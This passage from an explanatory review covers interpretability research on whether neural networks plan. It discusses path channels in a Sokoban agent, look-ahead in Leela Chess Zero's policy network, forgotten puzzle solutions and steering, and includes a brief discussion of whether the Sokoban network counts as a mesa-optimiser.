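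Bush and colleagues infer that the agent evaluates plans from the way bad routes disappear, but local rules could produce the same pictures. A route that runs into an obstacle might fade while another grows, without the network comparing the two. Taufeeque and colleagues also show a level where the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target, a failure that a thorough comparison should prevent. The agent resolved this same conflict in the examples from the other study. Deciding between these accounts requires knowing what the network's weights do. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later traced some of them in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and described a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm".

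### Other networks and other games

The DRC's repeated passes and board-shaped memory might seem to encourage planning, so Bush and colleagues also examined other networks. One was a fairly ordinary recurrent network with nine layers that made a single pass per move. It solved 94.2% of new levels, and probes could read its plans clearly only in layers 6 to 9. Changing the box's route worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate in layer 8. This shows that a layer where probes can read the plan is not always the best place to change it.

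They also trained a network with 24 blocks and no memory. The single-square probes for box pushes improved until about the tenth block and those for the agent's path until about the sixteenth, as if the network first computed where the boxes should go and then how to walk there. Interventions worked in the early blocks, but only with vectors four times as strong as before. Taufeeque and colleagues found readable plans in another network without memory, with an F1 score of 84.5% for box directions. Its plans did not improve during an episode because it had to recompute them at every move. An agent can therefore form a plan without memory, but it needs memory to keep working on the same plan from one move to the next.

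Evidence from other games is thinner. In Mini PacMan, where the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it, Bush and colleagues found little trace of the agent's approach direction. After some experimenting, they had more success with concepts limited to the next 16 steps, and the decoded paths seemed to run forwards to a pill or an edible ghost. They describe this as a different kind of planning, with a varying horizon. The result is more a hypothesis than a finding, because they adjusted the concept until a probe could read it and didn't test it with interventions.

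*Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, Bush's post about the same research, adds an experiment with mazes. A DRC agent was trained on mazes of up to 25×25 squares. When it was given enough passes, probes could decode paths from its activations in mazes as large as 199×199. These were individual examples, and the agent's final stage doesn't fit mazes that large, so they show a path forming in the network, not the agent following it.

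Foraging is a messier problem than any of these puzzles. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained a recurrent network to survive in ForageWorld, a 96×96 world with predators and patches of food that run out and slowly refill. The agent sees only its immediate surroundings and enters a new world each time it dies. It learned to explore in loops from its starting point and later to travel between patches it had found. It was more likely to return to patches where it had been recently or had found a lot of food.

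Simmons-Edler and colleagues could predict the agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead from the network's activations, which they call a strong indicator of planning. The distance is impressive for an agent trained without a model of its world. However, they had also trained the network to track the agent's current position, which should make positions easier to decode. And if the agent usually takes the same path from one patch to the next, its current position and heading may be enough to predict where it will be 50 steps later. The researchers also point out that an agent walking towards food could be following a planned route or deciding from moment to moment. The decoding result therefore meets at most the first of the three conditions. To test the third, someone would have to change the predicted destination inside the network and see whether the agent goes there.

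## How does the Sokoban network compute its plans?

The arrows that probes decode from the Sokoban network show routes growing and disappearing, but not what causes these changes. The causes lie in the network's weights, which number only about 1.3 million, few enough for people to study directly. Taufeeque and colleagues studied them in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which they describe as a partial reverse-engineering. They first released the work in 2025 as *Interpreting learned search*. The final version, for ICLR 2026, omits "search" from its title and calls the network's method a "planning-like algorithm".

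Most of the weights that matter here are in kernels, the 3×3 blocks of weights through which one channel influences another. A kernel can encode a movement. If its only large weight is on the left neighbour, every square of the second channel copies the square to its left in the first, so the whole pattern moves one square to the right.

### Channels that store a direction

The researchers labelled the network's 96 channels by hand. In 20 of them, a strong activation on a square means the agent will push a box off that square in one particular direction. Other channels represent the agent's own steps in the same way or combine several directions. They call channels that store future moves "path channels".

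To check the labels, they tried to predict each channel's activations, first from the objects on the current board and then from those objects plus the directions of future moves. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual activations.

| What the channel represents | Channels | Current objects only | Future moves added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushes in one direction | 20 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
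| Agent moves in one direction | 18 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Several directions combined | 29 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Targets, boxes or the agent | 8 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| No label | 21 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Future moves greatly improve the predictions for path channels and hardly matter for channels that mark objects, as expected from their labels. The first column is a weak comparison, though, because the regression uses only what is on one square at a time. The labels are also incomplete, since future moves help predict even the unlabeled channels, and the correlations for path channels are well below 1. Taufeeque and colleagues regard these correlations as lower bounds because the agent's later moves can't account for routes that the network considers and rejects.

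Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both because a box may cross the same square twice. Suppose the agent will push a box right from a square and later push a box down from it. A short-term channel holds the push to the right, and a long-term channel holds the push down. While the first push is pending, its channel suppresses the short-term channel for "down". Once the agent has made that push, the suppression ends and the second push passes from the long-term channel to the short-term one. The probes that predicted only the next push off each square could not have revealed the second push.

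### How a route grows

Encoder kernels connect the screen to the channels. They place the first fragments of a path near boxes and targets, and plan-extension kernels then lengthen these fragments.

A box pushed right moves one square right, where the agent can push it right again. The forward kernel for this direction therefore copies activation one square to the right. The backward kernel copies activation one square to the left, because the box may have come from that square. Forward kernels extend routes from the boxes, and backward kernels extend them from the targets.

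Turning requires kernels that connect channels for different directions. A box that has just moved right might next go down, so activation in a "right" channel produces some activation in a "down" channel on the square where the box would land. The weights for turning are much smaller than those for going straight, so a route tends to continue straight until a signal from a target or an obstacle stops it.

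Each convolution can move information by only one square. The network has several channels for the same direction, spread over its layers, so a route can pass from layer to layer and grow by several squares before the agent moves.

This description simplifies the weights. The movement pattern is clear when the researchers average the kernels between channels of the same kind, after correcting for the many channels that store their patterns a square or two away from the squares they refer to. Many individual kernels also show the pattern, but most of those that link the "down" channels do not. The averages are good evidence of what the kernels do together, but they don't show what else the individual kernels do.

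### Removing a bad route

A route that leads into a wall has to disappear so that another can take its place. The network does this with negative activations, which come from the way each layer computes its output. Its units have gates, quantities that scale other quantities. In simplified form, the activation *h* of a channel at one square is

*h* ≈ *o* × tanh(μ + *i* × *j*),

where *i*, *j* and *o* are gates computed from the screen and the current activations, and μ is a constant.

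The full formula also includes a separate memory, the cell state, and a "forget" gate that controls how much of it the network keeps. The researchers simplified the formula after replacing each part with its average. Replacing *i*, *j*, *o* or *h* left the network unable to solve any level. Replacing the forget gate lowered performance by only 2.66%, and replacing the cell state at the start of each step lowered it by 21.28%. The simplified formula therefore covers most of what the network does, but leaves out something the network needs to solve some levels.

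The gate *o* is often negative on wall squares. If a route reaches a wall, its activation there becomes negative, and the extension kernels carry the negative value back along the route, just as they carry positive values. The last part of the route then fades, and an alternative can grow from an earlier square.

Taufeeque and colleagues show this on a 20×20 level with a dead end. A route grew backwards from a target until it reached a junction, where it continued upwards rather than turning left because the weights for going straight are larger. It then turned at one wall and ran into another. Negative activation spread back from the second wall and weakened the upward route at the junction, so the route turned left instead and met the one coming from the box. When the researchers forced the activations at the second wall to be positive, the network kept the bad route and continued it straight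 through the wall.

They also tested this on 512 levels, looking for moments when a stored push lost more than half its activation just after a neighbouring square had become negative. They then made the negative value positive and checked whether the push survived. In the paper's first version, it did in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to the other uses of negative values in short-term channels, such as helping to choose between directions. That is reasonable, but it means spreading negative values account for only about half of these sudden losses in the short-term plan.

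### Choosing between two equal routes

In another of the paper's examples, a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. The researchers followed both routes from pass to pass, with three passes for each move.

By the second pass, the encoder has started both routes, and the "down" and "right" channels have similar activations on the box's square. The extension kernels lengthen the routes from both ends and around the corners until the eighth pass. Meanwhile, the two channels inhibit each other through kernels that subtract each direction's activation from the others on the same square, so a small difference between them grows. By the sixth pass, at the end of the second step, "down" dominates on the box's square. The extension kernels then reinforce its route, and the other route fades.

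A toy example shows why a small lead is enough. "Down" starts at 1.0 and "right" at 0.9, and each pass replaces each activation with 1.5 times itself minus 0.5 times the other. The values become 1.05 and 0.85, then 1.15 and 0.75. The gap doubles each time, and on the fifth pass "right" drops below zero. Two equal values would never separate under this rule, but in the real network "down" reinforces itself slightly more than "right" does, which breaks the tie.

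The researchers tested the explanation by setting the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active, as the explanation predicts. This is strong evidence because the edit removed a specific set of connections.

The group's earlier study had found no sign that the network held competing plans at the same time. The probes gave each square only one arrow, so they would have missed such plans. The channels in this example show that two plans can be active at once, at least for a few passes.

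### From the plan to the next move

To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it, so one of the kernels into an agent channel copies the downward box pushes and shifts them up one square. The agent channels then use their own extension kernels to find a path from the agent to the box. Four further channels, one for each direction, pick the agent's next move. Another four spread that choice across the whole board, where the network's final stage reads it. The researchers could make the agent take a randomly chosen action with high accuracy by editing either set of four channels.

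This order may explain why the earlier interventions on the agent's path were much less effective than those on the boxes. The network derives much of the agent's path from the box routes, so changing the path alone conflicts with routes that are still in place. After each move, the encoder kernels use the new positions of the agent and boxes on the screen to erase that move from the plan.

### Do the path channels carry the plan?

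If the path channels carry a plan from one move to the next, the agent should solve fewer levels when they can't. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by restricting groups of channels to what the network can compute within a single step, which removed what the channels had built up in earlier steps. The table shows how much the solve rate on medium levels dropped.

| Channels that lost their stored state | Number | Drop in solve rate |
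|---|---|---|
| All planning channels | 59 | 57.6% (± 2.8) |
| Random selection of planning channels | 37 | 41.3% (± 2.4) |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% (± 1.9) |

The middle row controls for the number of channels disturbed. Disturbing 59 channels would probably do more harm than disturbing 37, whatever they stored, but the planning channels still matter about four times as much as the others when the numbers are equal. The 10.5% doesn't mean that the other channels are unimportant. To reach a total of 37, this group must include the eight channels that select the next move, as well as those that mark objects and those without a label. The network can recompute a target's position or the next move at every step, so these channels depend little on their past values.

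Taufeeque and colleagues also report that interventions on the path channels worked better than interventions with the earlier probes. They attribute this to the probes giving some weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. That weight helps a probe predict the push, but it is useless or harmful when a researcher uses the probe's vector to change the push.

Knowing the mechanism also helped the researchers repair the network's failure on large zigzag levels. In the path channels, a route's activation weakens as the route gets longer and fades out after 10 to 15 squares. For example, if each square passed on 90% of its activation, 35% would remain after 10 squares and 21% after 15. The researchers multiplied two sets of kernels, which maintain and update the activations, by 1.2. In this example, that would raise 90% to 108%. The network then solved zigzag levels up to 25×25, compared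 with 15×15 before, and a version of the dead-end level up to 40×40.

A larger increase could make the plan unstable. With a factor of 1.4 on the 40×40 level, the route got stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere changed rapidly and at random. The repair supports the explanation that activation fades with distance, but is weaker evidence about which channels are responsible. Strengthening only the kernels of the path channels worked less well, which is surprising if those channels do most of the planning.

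Like feature visualisation, this work examines what single channels respond to, and in this network single channels did represent readable concepts. But an image that maximises a channel could easily mislead. One of the main channels for pushing boxes down marks those pushes with negative activations, so its strongest positive response would come from something else. Taufeeque and colleagues could correct for this because they saw the channel's activations during play, traced the kernels that use its negative sign, and checked the label by intervening. Sparse autoencoders, network pruning and automated circuit-finding methods had not worked well on this network.

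### A transition model and a value function?

The plan-extension kernels contain some of the knowledge in a transition model, which predicts the result of an action. They encode where a box lands after a push in each direction, and the network marks a push into a wall as invalid. The final abstract's phrase, "part of a learned transition model", seems right because a full model would return the whole next board, including the agent's new position and the effect of one moved box on the others. The kernels described so far supply only the box's displacement. The agent learned this rule without being given it or being trained to predict anything about the next board.

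Taufeeque and colleagues also liken the path channels to a Q function, which estimates the future reward of taking a given action in a given state, but this comparison is looser. Targets produce positive activation and walls produce negative activation. Both spread along the route, and the network selects the direction with the stronger activation. But each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so a value function should be lower for a long route than for a short one, and the activations don't show this difference. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because both routes grow at about the same speed and the shorter one connects first.

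The researchers demonstrated this by starting the network with two partly finished routes already in its activations. One route was 13 squares long and the other 7, and each needed two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer route because its activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route needed three more squares instead of two, the network chose the shorter one. The activations therefore rank routes by how quickly and strongly they connect, which usually agrees with the reward but isn't an estimate of it. The researchers say the network's separate value output probably depends on the number of active squares in the path channels, and so would take length into account.

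The final abstract doesn't mention a value function, but the paper's discussion still refers to the network's "learned value function". Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues are more guarded in the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, where they write of "sort of a value function".

### Is the network a learned optimiser?

The same slides call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Training fits this definition because it searches for good weights. If the trained network is also an optimiser, it is a mesa-optimiser.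 Its objective may then differ from the one used in training, which could lead to goal misgeneralisation.

Behaviour can't show whether a network meets this definition. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well without optimising anything. *Pacing outside the box*, a 2024 post from the research organisation FAR AI, called the Sokoban network a mesa-optimiser, mainly because it plays better with extra passes of computation. One commenter asked whether those passes might just let it extract more complex features, as a deeper network would. In FAR AI's study from the same year, Taufeeque and colleagues thought an internal search very likely but could not rule out "multi-step heuristics". In a later revision, they leaned against search.

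The weight analysis answers the commenter's question fairly well. During the extra passes, the network extends routes, removes those that fail, and chooses among the rest. This loosely meets the first half of the definition, although the network never lists complete plans and compares them. It compares activations on single squares, which reflect what lies further along a route only because the kernels have carried that information to those squares.

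The second half is harder to satisfy. No one has identified a component that takes a plan and returns a score. The network's preference for targets comes from the encoder, its avoidance of walls from a gate, and its preference for short routes from the speed at which activation spreads. Taufeeque and colleagues treat these together as a learned objective and conclude that their work settles whether there are mesa-optimisers that act in an environment. Someone who takes "explicitly represented" literally could accept all their measurements but reject that conclusion.

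*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, from an earlier project in the same research programme, describes a network trained on labelled 9×9 mazes and then run on a 33×33 one. The network seemed to spread positive values from the two ends of the path and negative values from the dead ends until only the path remained. The post calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but not a very useful one for studying more capable systems because its range of goals is so limited. The mazes had no loops, so each had only one path to find. The Sokoban network also has to choose between routes, which makes it a better example of a learned optimizer, but its known goals are nearly as narrow.

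The one known mismatch between the network's objective and its reward is harmless. Taking the 13-square route instead of the 7-square one reduces the reward by about 0.6 because of the extra pushes, while solving the level earns a bonus of 10. The researchers also had to set up the starting activations to produce that choice. The evidence for an internal objective would be stronger if researchers replaced it, for instance by changing what the network treats as a target, and found that the same machinery then planned for the new goal.

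### What remains unexplained

The account has other gaps besides the 21 unlabeled channels. The agent sometimes pushes one box for a few steps, moves another, and then returns to the first to save distance, but the account doesn't explain how the network decides when to switch. Small changes that should make no difference, such as moving the agent one square or altering the shape of an obstacle, can also change which plan the network chooses.

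The detailed analysis covers one trained network. For the paper's final version, the researchers also found the same mutual inhibition between directions in networks from four other training runs, so at least that mechanism isn't an accident of one run. Networks with a different design may plan differently. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) used probes to decode developing plans from related Sokoban agents, but did not trace the kernels that produce them.

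The conference slides suggest the network as a test case for automating this kind of research. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tried something similar with the earlier probing study. They gave a team of six AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms plans, but withheld the published findings and disabled web access. Over three runs, the team recovered an average of 8.33 of the study's 11 main findings. It was good at finding concepts with probes but weaker at intervening on the network and explaining the mechanism. It did not recover the finding that routes grow from both ends, even though the agents' underlying models may have seen the published study in training.

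## Does a chess network look ahead?

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that its developers built to win games, whereas researchers trained most of the Sokoban networks to study them. Chess, unlike Sokoban, has an opponent, so a plan has to allow for the other side's replies. Like AlphaZero, Leela combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) left out the search and studied the network's policy, which chooses a move in a single pass. A bot that plays this way with a slightly smaller network has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, far better than most amateurs but clearly below the best human players.

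As in AlphaZero, the policy learns to imitate the search. The training target for each move is the share of the search's visits that went to it. If 720 of 800 visits went to a knight sacrifice, for example, its target is 90%. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from the searches of an earlier Leela network. Unlike the Sokoban agents, it was therefore trained on the results of looking ahead, but it has to reproduce them without running a search. It could do this by recognising patterns that usually make a move good, or by working out some of the later moves internally.

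The network is a transformer with 15 layers, and it keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which pass information between squares. Each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which set how much information it copies from each square to every square. A single layer can therefore carry information across the whole board, while AlphaZero's convolutional network takes several layers to do this. The score for a move depends only on the final activations at the square where the piece starts and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores future moves on the squares they involve.

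### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

The researchers started with about 900,000 Lichess puzzles. In each puzzle only one move wins, and the database lists the best line of play for both sides. Each turn counts as one move, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move looks like a blunder to anyone who doesn't consider the rook move.

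Simple rules can solve many puzzles, so the researchers discarded any in which a much smaller network gave more than 10% probability to one of the player's moves. They kept only puzzles that Leela solved and in which the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. Jenner and colleagues explain in the conference version that a solved puzzle has one correct line to look for, whereas a failed one could involve any of many wrong lines. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83% of them, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because it captures a sacrificed piece.

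Activation patching also needs a second position to copy activations from. The researchers generated a few hundred altered versions of each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing one, or moving another piece. They kept versions that reduced Leela's probability for the best move to less than 10% but hardly changed the small network's estimate of that move. Of these, they chose the one that changed the small network's policy least. Such an alteration probably matters for a reason that simple rules miss, but that reason may not be look-ahead. Leela's network has more than 200 times as many weights as the small one, so it could also have learned subtler patterns.

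### The square of the third move

The researchers patched one square in one layer at a time and measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. A drop of 1.88, for example, lowers a move's probability from 50% to 13%.

Unsurprisingly, patching had the largest effect on the square the researchers had altered in the early layers, and on the square where the first move lands in the last layers. In the middle layers, the landing square of the third move became important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, while the largest effect from any of the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. The landing square of a move that the player can't make until the next turn therefore holds information that affects the current choice.

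This information has to reach the first move's square. Patching the output of L12H12, an attention head in layer 12, had a far larger effect than patching any other single head. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 weights was the one that copies information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting just that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles (a drop of 1.5 takes a probability of 50% down to 18%). Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

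These results depend on the type of puzzle. When the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, removing the other 4,095 weights had a larger effect than removing the single weight. L12H12 is therefore one route the information takes in some positions, mostly sacrifices, and other routes must exist.

Other heads seem to compute what the third move would achieve. The attention patterns of 22 heads resemble a knight's moves, 27 a bishop's and 29 a rook's. When a puzzle's third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the rook's landing square, except back to the square it came from. The network could then still represent the move, but not what the rook would attack from its new square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces or using a random square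 had little effect. This is some of the best evidence for look-ahead in the study, because the effect depended on which piece was going to move.

The researchers also trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. It compares the activations at the first move's landing square, *h*₁, with those at each candidate square *y*:

score(*y*) = (*Uh*ᵧ) · (*Vh*₁).

The learned matrices *U* and *V* each reduce a list of 768 activations to 32 numbers, and the square with the highest score is the prediction. An attention head determines which squares to connect in the same way, so the probe tests whether the network's activations contain the information L12H12 would need. On puzzles held back from training, the probe was right 92% of the time using activations after layer 12. The same probe reached 15% on a network with random weights.

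The interventions are better evidence of look-ahead than the probe's 92% accuracy. The comparison with an untrained network shows that this accuracy depends partly on what the trained network learned. But the probe has nearly 50,000 weights, and the third move follows almost uniquely from each position, so any network that represents threats well could make that move easier to predict, even without looking ahead. A stricter comparison would train the probe on the small network that failed these puzzles.

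### Longer lines and different positions

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for moves further ahead in the same network. Patching the landing square of the fifth move affected the output in most types of five-move puzzle. Probes also predicted the seventh move (the player's fourth) better than chance, but their accuracy was low. Cruz concludes that this is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

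Cruz sorted puzzles by whether their moves land on the same squares. In a "112" puzzle, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, as in the knight sacrifice. In a "123" puzzle, all three squares differ. L12H12 was the most important head in 112 puzzles and less important in the others. No single head had a strong effect in 123 puzzles, which suggests either that several heads contribute to look-ahead in those puzzles or that look-ahead matters less there.

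In longer lines, the same patterns mattered at later moves. The fifth move's square had a strong effect in puzzles of type 11223, where the second capture repeats the pattern of the first, and almost none in type 11233. L12H12 mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in other lines. The repeated patterns are consistent with either a general mechanism that the network applies at several points in a line or a set of learned tactical patterns. Cruz accepts that the experiments don't show whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

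Haoxing Du's 2023 post *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* shows why the two are hard to separate. It examines Leela Zero, a separate program that replicates DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, and focuses on ladders. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones across the board, and every move forces the reply. The group dies if the chase reaches the edge, but a friendly stone in its path, called a ladder breaker, can save it. To judge a ladder correctly, a human player follows the sequence many moves ahead.

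One of the Go network's 256 channels was overwhelmingly important for detecting ladder breakers, and it detected them in about the earliest layer that could receive the necessary information. Because a ladder runs diagonally, a network might scan the diagonal for stones without representing each move. A correct judgment about the distant future is therefore weak evidence that a network represents the moves leading to it. The chess experiments partly avoid this problem because they tested the squares of particular future moves.

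### Solutions that disappear in the last layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that a chess network often fails to play the winning move even when its look-ahead has found it. They used the logit lens to read a complete policy from every layer. For each layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the activations through the remaining normalisation steps to the policy head.

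The policy head expects activations from the last layer, so these early policies might have been meaningless. The researchers checked by having them play in a tournament. The policy read from the input alone had an Elo rating of 351. The rating rose to 1,082 at layer 10, 1,670 at layer 13 (the next-to-last, counting from 0) and 2,268 for the complete network. The steady rise suggests that the early policies are meaningful, and the last layer adds about 600 points.

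In some puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move highest but the complete network chose another move. In one, White can force checkmate by sacrificing the queen on c8. The sacrifice had a probability of 62% at layer 12 and 54% at layer 13, but only 29% in the final output, which ranked a capture on a7 higher. The network's value head gave White a 100% chance of winning after the sacrifice and a 99% chance of losing after the capture.

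Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 of them from the Lichess database, using the same kind of filters as Jenner and colleagues, and compared them with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They also required the network to find each of the player's later moves after the earlier ones had been played. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles and ends in checkmate in almost half. In 68.3% of them, the network chose a quiet move instead.

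An intermediate layer might have ranked the right move highest by luck, since each puzzle has 15 readings before the final one (from the input and 14 layers). The researchers therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square had the same pattern of effects as in solved puzzles, but the effects were somewhat smaller. The probe for the third move reached 79%, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The researchers count it as a sign of look-ahead when the effect at the third move's square exceeds 95% of the effects at random squares. This was true of 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles that were suitable for patching.

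They also tested whether the intermediate solution depended on look-ahead. They selected 2,068 puzzles that showed this sign and for which layer 13 still ranked the correct move highest. Then they removed attention weights and recorded how often the correct move was no longer ranked highest there.

| Weights removed | Correct move lost its top place |
|---|---|
| Third move's square to first move's, in L12H12 | 29.9% |
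| All 4,095 other weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| Only the largest of those other weights | 5.8% |
| Third move's square to first move's, in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| Largest other weight in each of those two heads | 7.5% |

The comparisons show that the look-ahead connection often helped produce the solution. But in more than half of these puzzles, the correct move remained the network's top choice even without either connection. Sandmann and colleagues point out that the information can take other routes, so their figures are lower bounds. Some of the intermediate solutions may also have come from simpler rules, and the experiment can't show how many.

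In the forgotten puzzles where look-ahead did produce the solution, it affected the output, but the network played a different move. For example, in one mate-in-two puzzle, removing the single weight in L12H12 cut the winning move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. By the usual standard for interventions, the network used the information about the third move. But a researcher who knew only that would have wrongly predicted that the network would play the winning move, because stronger influences in the final layer favoured another one. Evidence that a concept affects the output therefore doesn't show that it determines the agent's choice.

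### Steering away from safe play

The quiet moves suggested to the researchers that the last layers favour safety. To measure this, they used Stockfish's scores for properties such as king safety and threats, the same kind of concepts that McGrath and colleagues had used as probe targets. For each legal move *m*, they calculated how much the move changes a concept *c*, then averaged the changes according to the policy π read from a layer:

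preference = Σ π(*m*) × (*c* after *m* − *c* before *m*).

If a layer gives 70% to a move that raises king safety by 10 points and 30% to one that lowers it by 20, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats or expose the opponent's king. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

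To test whether a preference for safety hides the solutions, the researchers tried to reverse this shift by steering. Using 10,000 positions from ordinary games, they calculated which direction in a layer's activations would most increase the complete network's preference for a concept. They added or subtracted that direction at all 64 squares. They picked the best steering strength on a random half of 10,000 general puzzles, tested it on the other half, and repeated this with 200 random splits.

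Reducing the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13 gave the best result, raising the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. Steering with most of the safety concepts gave much larger gains than steering with 50 random vectors did on average. At the best fixed strength, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the separately collected forgotten puzzles, excluding those that also appeared in the general set.

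The 71.7% is impressive, but it is easy to read too much into it. The network failed every forgotten puzzle before steering, so steering could not make the result worse, and the network was often already close to choosing the correct move. The researchers tested random vectors only on the general puzzles, so we don't know how many forgotten puzzles those vectors would have recovered. The 129 new failures on the general puzzles give a better idea of the harm steering can do.

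Besides restoring lost solutions, steering also found new ones. On the general puzzles, it solved 62.4% of the forgotten ones and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved, so nearly half of the 519 gains came from the second group. Puzzle solutions are often sacrifices, checks or captures, so any push towards aggressive moves should raise the score.

The researchers partly tested this explanation by measuring how well each of 31 Stockfish concepts distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from other moves. Concepts that did this better also tended to work better for steering, with a moderate correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety concepts worked better than expected from this relation. The fourth, the player's own king safety, worked only slightly better than expected and helped only in the last layers. So something besides the type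 of move seems to matter, although "safety" is the researchers' label for a group of Stockfish scores and may not match what the network computes.

Steering the network at layer 2 towards exposing the opponent's king raised the solve rate to 92.1%. In the forgotten puzzles that this recovered, the correct move's probability through the middle layers was nearly the same as without steering, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared in the final layer. Steering seems to have worked more by weakening whatever suppresses the solution in the final layer than by helping earlier layers find it. No one has yet traced the weights that suppress the solution.

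### Does training ask for the wrong move?

Leela's policy learns to match the results of a search, which can also make mistakes. If the search favored quiet moves in these positions, the network would be correctly matching its training target. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the self-play search on every puzzle with the original training settings.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
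|---|---|---|
| Average share of search visits on the solution | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Solution's median probability at layer 13 | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Solution's median probability in the final output | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Puzzles in which layer 13 is closer to the training target | 77.5% | 7.3% |

On the forgotten puzzles, the training target would have put almost all its weight on the solution, so these are real errors by the network. On the solved puzzles, the final layer makes the policy much better. The researchers suggest that the network learned to prefer safe moves because they are right in most games, and that it still prefers them in rare positions where they are wrong. The results fit this explanation, but a direct test would be to retrain the network on data with more sacrifices.

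The complete engine usually corrects the error. It found the solution to 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when it could examine 8 positions, and 99.1% when it could examine 2,048. The researchers saw solutions disappear in several other Leela networks of different sizes, but they ran the steering and look-ahead experiments on only one network.

### Is look-ahead the same as search?

Looking ahead along one line of play means working out what happens after a particular move, while searching also involves considering other moves and comparing the outcomes. Jenner and colleagues claim only that the network looks ahead along one line, and say they didn't test whether it compares lines.

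Cruz tested whether Leela considers several lines of play, using 609 positions in which the network gave about equal probability to two first moves, each with its own continuation. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. Cruz takes this as evidence that it does consider several lines.

The result shows that future moves in both lines can affect the choice, but it is weak evidence that the network compares them. Probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one move's score raises the other move's probability, even if the network calculated the two scores separately. For example, if there are only two moves and both have a score of 2, each has a probability of 50%. Lowering one score to 1 raises the other move's probability to 73%. L12H12 also seemed to carry information back along each line separately.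 The network may therefore evaluate a few lines in parallel and compare them only at the end, when it converts scores into probabilities.

Whether to call this search depends on the definition. The evidence from Leela does not meet the strict definition that Taufeeque and colleagues used for Sokoban. The network seems to represent parts of more than one line, but no one has shown how it generates them or found a value for each line that it uses to choose between them. The forgotten checkmates are also hard to reconcile with a search that controls the output, because such a search would not choose a quiet move over a forced mate it had found.

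The choice of puzzles also limits the conclusion. Jenner and colleagues kept 22,500 puzzles, 2.5% of the set they started with, because look-ahead seemed likely in them. They don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and no one has measured how often it does so in ordinary games.

Even in the selected puzzles, the network could be recognising a stored combination, such as a knight sacrifice that opens a file for a rook, instead of looking ahead. Either method would require information from the rook's future square. Cruz suggests testing the network on positions unlike those in its training data, or on chess with slightly changed rules. A stored combination should fail more often in these tests than a method that works out where the pieces can go. However, the normal moves of the pieces are built into this network's input, so any rule change would have to preserve those moves,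 or the network would have to be retrained.

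## How can a real concept be told from an artefact?

Look-ahead and a memorised combination can give the same results on ordinary chess positions. Most methods for finding concepts leave a similar doubt, because a concept that seems to be in the network can come from the probe, the data, the labels or the intervention instead. Researchers developed many of the tests for such artefacts on language models, but the tests work on any network whose activations can be read and changed.

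### When the probe computes the concept

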